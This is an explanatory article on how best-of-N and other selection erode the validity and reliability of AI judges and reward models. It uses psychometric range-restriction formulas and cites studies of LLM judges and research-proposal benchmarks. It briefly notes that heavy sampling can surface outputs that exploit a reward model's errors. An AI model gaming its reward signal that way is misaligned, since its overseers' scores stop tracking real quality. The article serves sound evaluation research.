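# How Much Selection an AI Evaluation Can Bear Before It Loses Validity

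## Validity, reliability and selection: the ideas needed

Developers of AI systems use evaluations to choose as well as to measure. For example, a language model writes 1,000 answers to one question, a second model, the judge, scores each one, and the developer keeps the few with the highest scores, perhaps to show to a user or to train the next model on. Because the judge is imperfect, its scores may follow real quality fairly closely across all 1,000 answers and yet be nearly useless for telling which of the top ten is best. Psychologists who design hiring tests have worked on this problem since the 1940s, and much of what they learned applies to AI evaluations.

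The thousand answers are the pool, like the applicants for a job. The evaluator is whatever produces the scores used to select among them. Here it is an AI judge, but it could also be a reward model (a model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer), an automatic test or a human panel. True quality, which psychologists call the criterion, is what the score should track. In practice, it means quality as judged by a better and more expensive standard, such as a specialist's careful reading. Evaluators exist because of that expense. Labels from human experts take time and money, as *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several imperfect AI verifiers, points out, and a developer often has none for a given question.

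The selection ratio is the share of the pool that the developer keeps. Keeping 50 answers out of 1,000 gives a ratio of .05, and keeping 10 gives .01. A smaller ratio means stronger selection. In its 1999 guide to employment testing, the US Department of Labor advises employers to consider this ratio before deciding whether a test is good enough, because an employer with many openings, few applicants and undemanding work may reasonably accept a weak test.

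Best-of-N is the most severe form of selection. The model produces N answers and the developer keeps only the one with the highest score, so the selection ratio is 1/N. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) states that a larger N raises the expected score but requires more generation. Whether true quality also rises depends on the evaluator.

### Correlation, validity and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight-line relation. It is 1 when the figures fit a rising line exactly, −1 when they fit a falling line exactly, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Values in between can be interpreted using the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a figure from the average. If scores and quality correlate at .60 and their relation is a straight line, answers that score one standard deviation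 above average are, on average, .60 of a standard deviation above average in quality.

Validity is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and true quality in a stated group of outputs. According to the Department of Labor's guide, a test's validity holds only for a specific purpose and specific groups. A problem-solving test that predicts how managers perform may not meaningfully predict how clerks perform. Likewise, checking a judge on medical summaries establishes nothing about its scores for poems. Less obviously, a check on a whole pool of outputs also tells a developer little about the validity of the judge's scores within the top ten.

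Reliability is the correlation between two scorings of the same outputs by the same evaluator. It measures consistency, which is easy to achieve without validity. A judge that rewarded length could give each answer the same score every time and be wrong every time. High validity with low reliability is impossible, because an evaluator whose scores change substantially from one scoring to the next cannot agree closely with anything else. *Designing an Assessment Strategy*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, therefore treats reliability as a limit on validity. In the standard theory of test scores, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability.

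Reliability matters more when an evaluator's scores lie close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports the scores that one AI verification method gave to 180 recorded attempts by AI agents at 36 computer tasks. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between .45 and .55. Bunching does not in itself lower a correlation, since a correlation does not depend on the units of measurement. But when two candidates differ by a hundredth of a point, a small change from one scoring to the next can change which one ranks first.

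### Why a correlation shrinks at the top

An invented pool of eight answers, with marks out of 20, is small enough to check by hand.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| True quality | 14 | 9 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 15 |

The judge is off by exactly 3 points on every answer, too low on half of them and too high on the other half, and the direction of the error is unrelated to the score. Across all eight answers, the correlation between score and quality is .61. Discarding the lower half leaves E, F, G and H, and among these the correlation is .35.

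The judge's errors are as large as before, but the scores are now less spread out. In the full pool they run from 11 to 18, a range more than twice as large as an error of 3. Among the four survivors they run only from 15 to 18, so errors of 3 can reverse the order of the lowest and the highest.

The calculation uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. In the full pool, the scores have a variance of 5.25 and the errors a variance of 9. True quality is score plus error, so its variance is 14.25. The squared correlation between score and true quality is the scores' share of that total, 5.25 / 14.25, or .37. Among the survivors, the scores' variance drops to 1.25 while the errors' variance stays at 9, so the share is 1.25 / 10.25, or .12. Taking square roots gives correlations of .61 in the full pool and .35 among the survivors.

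Psychologists call this range restriction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define it as scores having a smaller standard deviation in the sample under study than in the applicant pool. Validity comes out lower in such a sample, and a standard formula predicts by how much.

Conversely, a more varied pool can raise validity, which should make anyone wary of a high figure. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on AI judges of search engines, observes that a high correlation with human rankings is easier to reach when the set of systems is larger and more varied, even if the judge struggles to separate the top systems. If a developer added a few pages of gibberish to the pool of eight and the judge recognised them as gibberish, the validity would go up, even though the judge would be no better at choosing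 between G and H.

### Two meanings of "validity collapses"

In the same table, the average true quality of the answers the developer keeps is 14.5 for the whole pool, 16.5 for the top four by score, and 17.5 for the top two. Quality therefore kept rising while the correlation fell, even though the judge has the top two answers in the wrong order.

People who say that an evaluation's validity collapses under selection may therefore mean either of two things. One is a loss of order, where the scores no longer rank the surviving answers correctly. The correlation between score and true quality among the survivors tests for this. The other is a loss of gain, where stricter selection no longer raises the true quality of the answers it chooses, and may even lower it. The test for this is a comparison of averages, since tightening the cut raises average quality as long as the answers it drops are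 worse, on average, than the answers it keeps. In the table, moving from the top four to the top two drops answers averaging 15.5 and keeps answers averaging 17.5. Where expected quality rises with score along a straight line, any positive correlation is enough for tightening to raise expected quality, even one so low that ranking the survivors by score would be of little use.

(Going on to keep only the top answer, H, would yield a quality of 15. In a pool of eight that is one unlucky draw. A loss of gain is a claim about what happens on average over many such selections.)

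Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example of a judge failing to rank answers. Four answers to one prompt have true qualities of .90, .70, .69 and .68, but the judge gives them all the same top score. The developer then has to choose at random, with an expected quality of about .74. This is no worse than choosing without a judge, but a judge that ranked the answers correctly would have selected the .90 answer. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of training against a reward model mainly to the same weakness, since the reward model cannot reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones.

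Loss of gain is more serious, and it happens only if something else also goes wrong at the top of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general worry that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) derive one condition under which more sampling first helps and then hurts, which is that correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers vary more.

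Confusing the two leads to mistakes in both directions. A developer who measures a correlation of .35 among the survivors and discards the judge gives up two points of quality on a 20-point scale. A developer who measures .61 in the whole pool and raises N without limit assumes that the relation between score and quality holds at scores far above any that have been checked. How much selection an evaluation can bear therefore depends on what the developer wants from it. The ranking of the finalists usually becomes untrustworthy early, as selection increases. Their average quality may or may not keep improving under very severe selection, and the validity in the whole pool is not enough to predict whether it will.

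### What hiring has in common with choosing among AI outputs

The mathematics of the problem began in biology. By 1896 the statistician Karl Pearson was convinced that the correlation between two organs differs from one local race of a species to another. Early in the development of a statistical theory of evolution, some researchers had hoped that this correlation might be constant across local races and so identify the species. Measurements on crabs at first seemed to support them, but a finer mathematical test of those figures, and of others taken from people, gave evidence against the idea. Pearson went on to work out how natural selection changes the correlations between normally distributed characteristics. His formulas also apply when an employer does the selecting.

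Selection tests came into large-scale use in the Second World War. Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, records that more than 600,000 men took the American test battery for air crew, which scored each man's aptitude as a pilot from 1 to 9. An early follow-up of nearly 10,000 cadets shows how well the scores predicted failure in training. Of the roughly one thousand cadets who had scored 9, 3.7 percent failed primary training for poor flying, compared with 69 percent of the 314 who had scored 1 but were sent to train anyway. After the war, psychologists applied the same methods to civilian hiring, where test scores and other predictors are usually less closely related to performance. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the best single predictor of job performance is the structured interview, with an average validity of .42.

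An employer and an AI developer face much the same problem. Each has more candidates than places. Each can easily get an imperfect score for every candidate now, but can learn how good the candidates really are only later or with much more effort. Range restriction distorts the assessment of the score if they judge it by how the chosen candidates turn out, as both are tempted to do.

AI pools can grow much larger than applicant pools at little cost. An employer rarely has 1,000 applicants for a single post, but a developer can reach the same selection ratio, .001, by running a model 1,000 times and keeping one output, and can reach a smaller ratio with more runs. Selection on AI outputs can therefore reach extreme scores at which nobody has ever checked the evaluator against the truth.

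The second difference favours the developer. An employer can't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job without hiring people regardless of their scores. Flanagan remarks that institutions generally oppose suspending an established procedure for long enough to evaluate it, though the Army Air Forces did so once, when they sent 1,143 men to pilot training whatever their scores. Psychologists developed elaborate corrections because they lacked data on the people they had turned away. An AI developer can usually collect the equivalent data, because the rejected answers are still on disk and an expert can be paid to mark a random sample of, say, fifty.

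### A judge with validity .60 and reliability .85

Suppose that in the pool of 1,000 answers, the judge's scores and the answers' true quality each follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which most cases lie near the average and very few lie far out. Assume also that the two are jointly normal, so that expected quality rises with score along a straight line, and that in the whole pool the judge's validity is .60 and its reliability is .85.

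These are reasonable figures for an AI judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported a correlation between an AI judge's scores and those of medical experts. The correlations ranged from .40 to .94, with a median of .69. The judge is very good by the standards of hiring, where OPM notes that the validity of a single assessment rarely exceeds .50. Its reliability is comfortably above the .70 that OPM considers acceptable for most purposes.

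A validity of .60 is still modest. Under the assumptions, the scores account for 36 percent of the variance in true quality. If the developer draws two answers at random, the one with the higher score is truly better about 70 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Among answers with the same score, true quality still has a standard deviation of .80, compared with 1 in the whole pool.

The reliability of .85 means that 15 percent of the variance in the scores is noise that would change if the judge scored the same answers again. Averaging many scorings of each answer would remove that noise but raise the validity only from .60 to about .65, because most of the judge's error would be the same in every scoring.

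Because the example assumes a straight line, expected quality keeps rising with the score, and stricter selection always raises the average quality of what this developer keeps, however small the selection ratio. The example therefore shows a loss of order but cannot show a loss of gain. A loss of gain requires the relation between score and quality to bend at the top, and a correlation measured over the whole pool is poor at detecting that bend because nearly all the answers lie near the middle.

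## Measure the evaluator on the choices it will make

The validity of .60 in the worked example describes 1,000 answers to a single question. Researchers testing an AI judge usually collect answers to hundreds or thousands of questions, have the judge score them all, and report one correlation for the whole set. A judge can do well on that measure and still be nearly useless at picking the best answer to any one question, which is what best-of-N requires.

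The first step is therefore to write down the choice the evaluator will make, by stating the pool, the unit, the true standard (the better but more expensive measure of quality) and the selection ratio. A pool contains only candidates that will compete with one another, such as sixteen answers from one model to one user's question. Answers to different questions belong in separate pools, because nobody will have to choose between them. The unit is what the developer picks, such as an answer, a whole model or a research proposal. The developer can then use the true standard to label a sample of these pools and measure the evaluator's validity within them.

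Whether an evaluator is good enough can depend on whether it is used to compare models or single answers. A company choosing between two models can average each model's scores over thousands of prompts (the questions or instructions that users type), and many of the evaluator's errors on single answers will cancel out. Landesberg therefore accepts overall agreement as a reasonable check for ranking models, but not for choosing among answers to one prompt.

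### What an overall correlation of .47 was worth

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious candidate answers, all from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg used a reference score that came with the dataset as the true standard, but concedes that this score is only a stand-in for quality.

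Over all 20,000 answers, the judge's scores correlated .47 with the reference scores, a little above the average for structured job interviews. That correlation reflects both how well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones and how well it tells good answers from bad ones within a prompt. To isolate the second ability, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, separately for the judge and the reference, and correlated the remainders. This within-prompt correlation was only .27.

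Two further measures describe the choice directly. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the best candidate. GPT-5 did so for 31.6 percent of prompts, where a blind pick from four would succeed about 25 percent of the time. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement that the judge delivers:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

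All three qualities are averages over prompts. A recovery of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 100 percent means it always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18.9 to 23.3.

The four answers have true qualities of .90, .70, .69 and .68. A random pick yields .7425 on average and a perfect pick yields .90, so a judge can add at most .1575. If a judge tied only the .90 and .70 answers at the top, its picks would average .80, a recovery of 37 percent with a top-1 accuracy of 50 percent. If a judge always preferred the .70 answer, its recovery would be −27 percent, because a random pick does better on average.

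Now suppose a second, harder prompt has four answers that are each worse by .60, with true quality of .30, .10, .09 and .08. The judge gives 90 to every answer to the first prompt and 30 to every answer to the second. Across the eight answers, its scores correlate .96 with true quality, but its recovery on each prompt is zero.

Real data contain a milder version of the same effect. In Landesberg's study, 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. Some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is the within-prompt correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two within-prompt shares of variance, here .27 × √(.26 × .19), or about .06. The other .41 of the overall .47 came from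 differences between prompts.

The overall correlation would still have been .41 if GPT-5 had been unable to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, and about .63 if it had scored the answers to every prompt in exact proportion to their quality. The measure that developers usually report would therefore differ by about .2 between a useless selector and a perfect one.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

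| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The best judge, GPT-5.2, recovered more than three times as much as GPT-5 had in the main study, so the within-prompt correlation of .27 is a poor guide to newer judges, and this correlation still needs to be measured. Recovery is worth measuring too, because Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower within-prompt correlation.

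Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about .4. That threshold is rough, since in the same analysis a correlation of .17 should be enough to recover 25 percent, but GPT-5 recovered only 21 percent with a correlation of .27.

Adjusting a weak judge's scores to match the reference can improve the correlation that is usually reported without changing which answers win. Landesberg tried this on all five judges with a method that changes the spacing of scores but never reverses their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, while recovery fell by about 0.3 of a percentage point.

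### The candidates have to be the real ones

Recovery and top-1 accuracy also mislead when the test pool differs from the pool in use. Landesberg's dataset included a fifth answer to each prompt, written to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from .47 to .82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The fifth answer, like the gibberish added to the pool of eight, only gave GPT-5 some easy decisions. A developer whose model rarely writes hopeless answers would seldom need GPT-5 to make them.

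The gap between overall and within-prompt correlations also depends on the mix of prompts. On 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers marked right or wrong, only 30 percent of the variance in correctness came from differences between problems, so the two correlations were closer, at .38 overall and .30 within prompts. The overall correlation is least trustworthy when prompts differ greatly in difficulty and the candidates for each prompt are similar.

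Ordinary best-of-N has that second feature, since all N answers come from one model. Landesberg ran a small trial with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 the true standard. The correlation was .70 overall and .29 within prompts, and recovery was 2.2 percent. The same judge had recovered 43.6 percent in the comparison above, where the candidates came from several sources and the standard was different. The trial is too small to establish the size of the drop, but it shows that a developer should not rely on a recovery figure measured on someone else's candidates.

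A judge's accuracy also depends on how much it scores at once. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources over many steps and then write a report. They had a language model insert one error into a copy of each record of an agent's work, such as a citation that does not support its claim, and two trained annotators confirmed the error. A judge passed if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged copy. GPT-5.4 passed 37.1 percent of the time when it scored whole records of the agent's reasoning, and 55.7 percent when it scored only the affected step, with the preceding steps as context. A developer who checked an evaluator on single steps would therefore overestimate how well it chooses among complete runs.

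### Ties and crowded scores

Landesberg's judge could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 66.5 percent of comparisons, while the reference scores tied in 16.1 percent. For 99 percent of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, so the final choice was nearly always a random pick among them.

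Many judges also crowd their scores into the upper part of the scale, where selection happens. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate a better and a worse answer to each of 5,000 prompts, using GPT-4's preferences to determine which was better. On a ten-point scale, the better answers often scored above 8, but some judges gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this happens because most answers seem strong when a judge sees them alone.

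On a five-point scale, one of the stronger judges, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored the better answer higher in 50.1 percent of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5 percent, and scored the worse answer higher in 7.4 percent. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1 percent but raised mistakes to 11.7 percent. On balance, the judge correctly ranked about three of every four additional pairs that the finer scale separated. The finer scale therefore helped this judge, but by less than the fall in ties suggests.

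Girrbach and colleagues also obtained finer scores from the same judges without asking for finer ratings. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it might write. If a judge puts a probability of .6 on 8 and .4 on 9, its weighted score is 8.4, which will seldom equal another answer's score. A related method scores a response by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. These two methods raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points.

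Breaking ties does not guarantee better choices. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer instead of using one. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Much of the score difference between previously tied answers was evidently noise.

How a developer handles the remaining ties can also change the result. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected a judge's votes on two candidates in groups of four, with each candidate appearing first in two of the votes. A judge that tends to favour whichever candidate comes first will often split such a group two against two. Making the judge's output less random produced more of these splits. The estimated effect of that change on accuracy differed by 9.84 percentage points depending on whether a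 split counted as an abstention or was settled by a coin toss. The votes were identical in both cases, so a reported accuracy is incomplete without the rule for ties.

### Choosing between two and choosing among several

A judge is less likely to tie two answers when it must compare them directly than when it scores each separately. Landesberg tested both methods on 7,000 pairs with GPT-5 as the judge. Direct comparison cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. In the 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference did not, direct comparison almost always produced a verdict, and 78.5 percent of those verdicts were correct.

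The 61.2 percent figure is higher than a developer should expect, for two reasons. The test used a best-of-2 choice, which is easier than best-of-4, and 500 of the pairs set a serious answer against the deliberately unhelpful one. The judge nearly always chose correctly in these control pairs, and Landesberg warns that they inflate overall recovery. Both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison between them is more informative than either method's recovery figure alone.

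It is unclear whether direct comparison keeps its advantage in larger sets. Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, which takes six calls to the judge instead of the four needed to score each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 prompts was 12.3 percent with direct comparison and 26.2 percent with separate scores. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts was 68.6 and 79.8 percent. Direct comparison did worse in both cases and used about twice as much text or more. But in a different analysis of 3,741 prompts, for which only some of the pairwise verdicts were available, GPT-5's recovery was 51.3 percent with direct comparison and 20.7 percent with separate scores. The samples differ too much to settle the question, since GPT-5's recovery with separate scores ranges from about 21 to 80 percent across them. A developer who plans to use best-of-4 selection needs to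 test the judge on sets of four answers to the intended prompts.

The same caution applies to benchmarks that report accuracy on pairs, as most do. Wang, He and colleagues tested judges of research agents both on single pairs and on larger sets, where the judge had to score the original record above all four to seven damaged versions. Accuracy was lower on the larger sets, and it fell more when the judge assessed long records of the agent's work than when it compared only final reports.

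Some of that fall would occur even if the judge were equally good at both tasks, because each additional rival is another chance for an undeserving candidate to receive a lucky score. Suppose that a judge prefers the original in 75 percent of single pairs, and that its errors are independent and normally distributed. Against five equally flawed rivals, it would put the original first only about 43 percent of the time, which is still much better than the 17 percent expected from guessing. Lower accuracy in the larger set therefore doesn't show that the judge has deteriorated, but it does mean that accuracy on pairs can't be used as an estimate of how often best-of-6 will find the right answer.

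Wang, He and colleagues report low accuracy even for single pairs. When judges scored whole records or reports separately, none exceeded 45.7 percent on errors of reasoning, 54.5 percent on errors in using tools or 47.5 percent on errors in final reports. Ties counted as failures, so a figure below 50 percent means that the judge often failed to register a flaw that the annotators could see. It does not necessarily mean that the judge did worse than chance.

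### Research proposals

People can judge the outputs in the examples so far fairly quickly, but they may need months of work to find out whether a research proposal is good. A developer who uses AI to generate research ideas will have far more proposals than anyone could carry out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose among proposals for AI safety research by asking them which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Every other model scored too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77 percent.

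The proposals had already passed through severe selection, so this could be mistaken for a test among top candidates. For each research question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals. A model acting as grader cut these to 20, and an AI agent, with some human feedback, then kept 3, a selection ratio of about .04. Any model whose ratings resemble the grader's may have lost part of its advantage before the test, because the grader had removed the proposals that model would have marked down.

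The proposals in each pair differed clearly in quality, at least according to the researcher who labelled them. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher, reporting strong confidence, had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale, where 1 is typical model output and 5 is the work of a full-time researcher. Of the 50 proposals in the benchmark, 36 scored 2 or 3, and the rule excluded any pairing of a 2 with a 3. TASTE therefore tests whether a model can recognise a large difference among proposals that have passed a first round of selection. Ranking near-equal finalists is a different and presumably harder task.

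People also find it harder to judge between similar candidates. In Baig and colleagues' study, when researchers made confident judgments about proposals for the same research question, other researchers agreed with 83 percent of those that involved a gap of at least 2 points. Agreement fell to 68 percent when smaller gaps were included, and to 53 percent among all the initial judgments, whatever the confidence. As the candidates become more alike, expert judgment becomes a less reliable standard, so a test of the finalists would need many more expert opinions on each pair.

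The benchmark also mixes two kinds of choice. In 74 pairs the proposals answered different research questions. In the other 18 they answered the same question, and only these pairs resemble best-of-N. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74. If they averaged that figure in the same way as the overall 60 percent, the model was right on only about 4 of the 18, or roughly 23 percent.

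Eighteen pairs are very few, but the researchers found a plausible cause. They had instructed the models to judge the idea itself and disregard how well it answered the question, but the models tended to favor the better answer anyway. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. As in Landesberg's results, the overall score conceals a weakness in choosing among candidates for the same prompt, but here the weakness comes from a specific mistaken preference and is therefore easier to correct.

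Both the 60 and the 77 percent are uncertain. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The human estimate rises to 83 percent if it includes only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent too little time on each proposal, which the commenter estimated at about ten minutes including discussion, and that Fable 5 had written too little and could not search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest. The labels also record only which proposals researchers preferred on reading them, because nobody carried out the projects to see which produced better research.

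Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41 percent. Guessing could produce a score that low on 92 pairs, so it does not show that the model's preferences were the opposite of the researchers'.

Success at a related task does not show that a model can judge proposals. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight AI research problems while a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. But a model in that test can correct a poor first idea after seeing the results, whereas a judge of proposals has only the text. A laboratory that cited TasteVal as its reason for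 letting a model choose which projects to fund would be relying on a test of a different kind of choice.

### Figures to record before selecting anything

A developer can collect all of the following from one labelled sample of complete, unfiltered pools. Some of them become difficult or impossible to reconstruct once selection has begun.

1. The pool, the unit, the true standard and the selection ratio, with a note of any filter that the candidates have already passed through.
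2. The correlation between score and true quality within pools, with the overall correlation beside it and the share of variance that lies between pools.
3. Recovery and top-1 accuracy at the value of N that the developer will use, with a margin of error that treats each prompt, not each answer, as one observation.
4. The share of pairs that tie, the share of pools with a tie at the top, and the rule for breaking ties.
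5. The average and standard deviation of the scores within pools, and a second scoring of the same outputs, both of which the calculation of shrinkage among the top outputs requires.
6. How often two people who apply the true standard independently agree, both on all pairs and on pairs of similar quality.

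## Calculate how far validity and reliability fall among the top outputs

A developer who knows an evaluator's validity in the whole pool can work out what it should be among the outputs that survive selection, without paying for more expert labels. The calculation takes two numbers: R, the validity in the pool, and u, the standard deviation of scores among the kept outputs divided by the standard deviation in the pool. If the evaluator's own scores did the selecting, its validity among the kept outputs is

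r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

The formula comes from Pearson's 1903 work on natural selection, and psychologists were applying it to test scores by the Second World War. Few AI papers use it, so the figures below for AI judges are calculated rather than measured.

The formula follows from the same steps as the eight-answer example. Scores and quality are measured in units of their standard deviations in the pool, so each has a variance of 1. If expected quality rises linearly with the score, quality equals R times the score, plus an error. The scores then contribute R² of the variance in quality, and the errors contribute the other 1 − R². Selection reduces the variance of the scores from 1 to u², so their contribution falls to R²u², while the errors still contribute 1 − R². The squared correlation is the scores' share of the new total, R²u² / (R²u² + 1 − R²), and its square root is the formula.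 In the pool of eight, R was .61 and u was √(1.25 / 5.25), or .49, which gives .35, as before.

The formula assumes that expected quality follows the same straight line at the top scores as in the middle, and that the evaluator's errors are equally spread at all scores. If the line flattens or errors grow among high scores, validity among the selected outputs will be lower than the formula predicts. A developer can check for both problems by comparing the highest-scoring fifth of the labelled sample with the rest, if that fifth contains enough outputs. Scores and errors do not have to follow a bell curve, but rare, very large errors can affect whether stricter selection still raises quality.

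### From the selection ratio to u

Once the pool exists, u is free to measure, because it depends only on the scores and the evaluator has already scored everything. A developer who wants to predict u before generating the pool can do so from the selection ratio, p, if the scores follow a normal distribution:

1. Find the cutoff c, in standard deviations above the average, that a share p of the scores exceeds. For the top 10 percent, c is 1.28.
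2. Divide the height of the normal curve at c by p. This gives m, the average score of the kept outputs. For the top 10 percent, m is .1755 / .10, or 1.755.
3. Calculate u² = 1 − m(m − c). For the top 10 percent, u² is .169 and u is .41.

The table applies this to the judge with a validity of .60, and to a weaker and a stronger judge.

| Share kept | Cutoff | u | Validity if R = .40 | Validity if R = .60 | Validity if R = .80 |
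|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 1.00 | .40 | .60 | .80 |
| 50% | 0.00 | .60 | .25 | .41 | .63 |
| 10% | 1.28 | .41 | .18 | .29 | .48 |
| 5% | 1.64 | .37 | .16 | .27 | .44 |
| 1% | 2.33 | .31 | .13 | .23 | .38 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | .26 | .11 | .19 | .33 |

Much of the loss in validity happens early. Discarding the lower half of the pool lowers the middle judge's validity by .19, and narrowing from there to the top 0.1 percent lowers it by only another .22. Its ability to order pairs follows a similar pattern. The higher-scoring of two random answers is truly better about 70 times in 100 in the whole pool, 59 times in the top 10 percent and 57 times in the top 1 percent.

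The fall is slow because of the shape of the bell curve. Far from the average, most of the scores above a cutoff lie just above it, and their standard deviation is roughly 1/c. The term R²u² then becomes too small to matter, and validity is approximately

r ≈ R / (c√(1 − R²))

For R = .60 this is .75 divided by the cutoff. The approximation is too high, but it gets closer as selection becomes stricter. For the top 0.1 percent it gives .24 and the exact figure is .19, while for one answer in a million it gives .16 and the exact figure is .14. Under these assumptions, validity never reaches zero, however strict the selection. Doubling the cutoff from 3.09 to 6.18 means selecting about one answer in three billion instead of one in a thousand, and the judge would still have a validity of .11.

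These calculations assume that R describes the pool from which the outputs are selected. For selection among answers to one prompt, R for GPT-5 in Landesberg's study is the within-prompt correlation of .27, not the overall .47. If a developer kept the half of a large set of such answers that GPT-5 scored highest, the formula would predict a validity of .17 among the answers kept. Starting from .47 would give .31, which is higher than GPT-5's within-prompt validity before any selection.

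The figures in the table are also averages over many pools. In a single top ten, a true correlation of .23 can easily be measured as anything from −.5 to .75. To test the prediction, a developer should label the top outputs from many pools and calculate the within-pool correlation among them.

Because AI judges often give tied scores, the developer should calculate u from the actual scores when they are available. If a judge gives every output in the top tenth the same score, u is 0 there, whatever value the table gives.

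### Reliability when the judge rescores its own favourites

Selection also lowers an evaluator's agreement with itself. Suppose that the developer keeps the judge's top 100 answers out of 1,000 and has the judge score them again. The same formula gives the correlation between the old scores and the new ones, with reliability in place of validity. For a reliability of .85 in the pool, the result is

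.85 × .41 / √(1 − .85² + .85² × .41²) = .55

Reliability is .70 among the top half of the pool and .45 among the top 1 percent. It falls because the answers differ much less from one another, while the noise in the judge's scores stays the same. A developer who ran the consistency check only on finalists would get a result below OPM's threshold of .70.

A different formula applies when something other than the judge's own score did the selecting, such as a second judge, a safety filter or a user's choice:

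reliability among the kept = 1 − (1 − reliability in the pool) / u²

Here u still refers to the scores of the judge under study. The noise in that judge's scores is unrelated to another judge's choices, so the noise variance stays at .15 while the total variance falls from 1 to u². Suppose we keep the 10 percent of outputs that a second judge scores highest, and the two judges' scores correlate .70. Then u falls only to .77, and the reliability of the judge under study falls to .75.

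This formula is badly wrong when the judge selects answers by its own scores. Some answers reach the top because noise raised their scores, so selection also narrows the spread of the noise. Assuming the noise is unchanged gives 1 − .15 / .169, or .11, but the correct figure is .55.

Even for one set of outputs, the measured reliability depends on whether the scores being correlated include those used for selection. If the developer keeps the top 10 percent on one scoring and then has the judge score those answers twice more, the two new sets of scores each have a variance of about .40. They correlate with each other at 1 − .15 / .40, or .62, but each correlates at only .55 with the scores used for selection. Reporting a reliability for finalists is therefore ambiguous without stating which scores were used to select them.

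### Validity when something else did the selecting

Validity also needs a more general formula when another variable did the selecting. Call that variable z. Let a be its correlation with the judge's score in the pool, let b be its correlation with true quality, and let k be 1 − u², where u is now the narrowing of z itself. The judge's validity among the kept outputs is

r = (R − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

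If z is the judge's own score, then a is 1 and b is R, and the expression reduces to the simpler formula.

In the example with two judges, suppose the second judge also has a validity of .60. The first judge then has a validity of .39 among the second judge's top 10 percent of outputs, compared with only .29 among its own top 10 percent. An evaluator that wasn't used to select the outputs keeps more of its validity because the selection narrows its scores less.

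### A thousand men sent to pilot training

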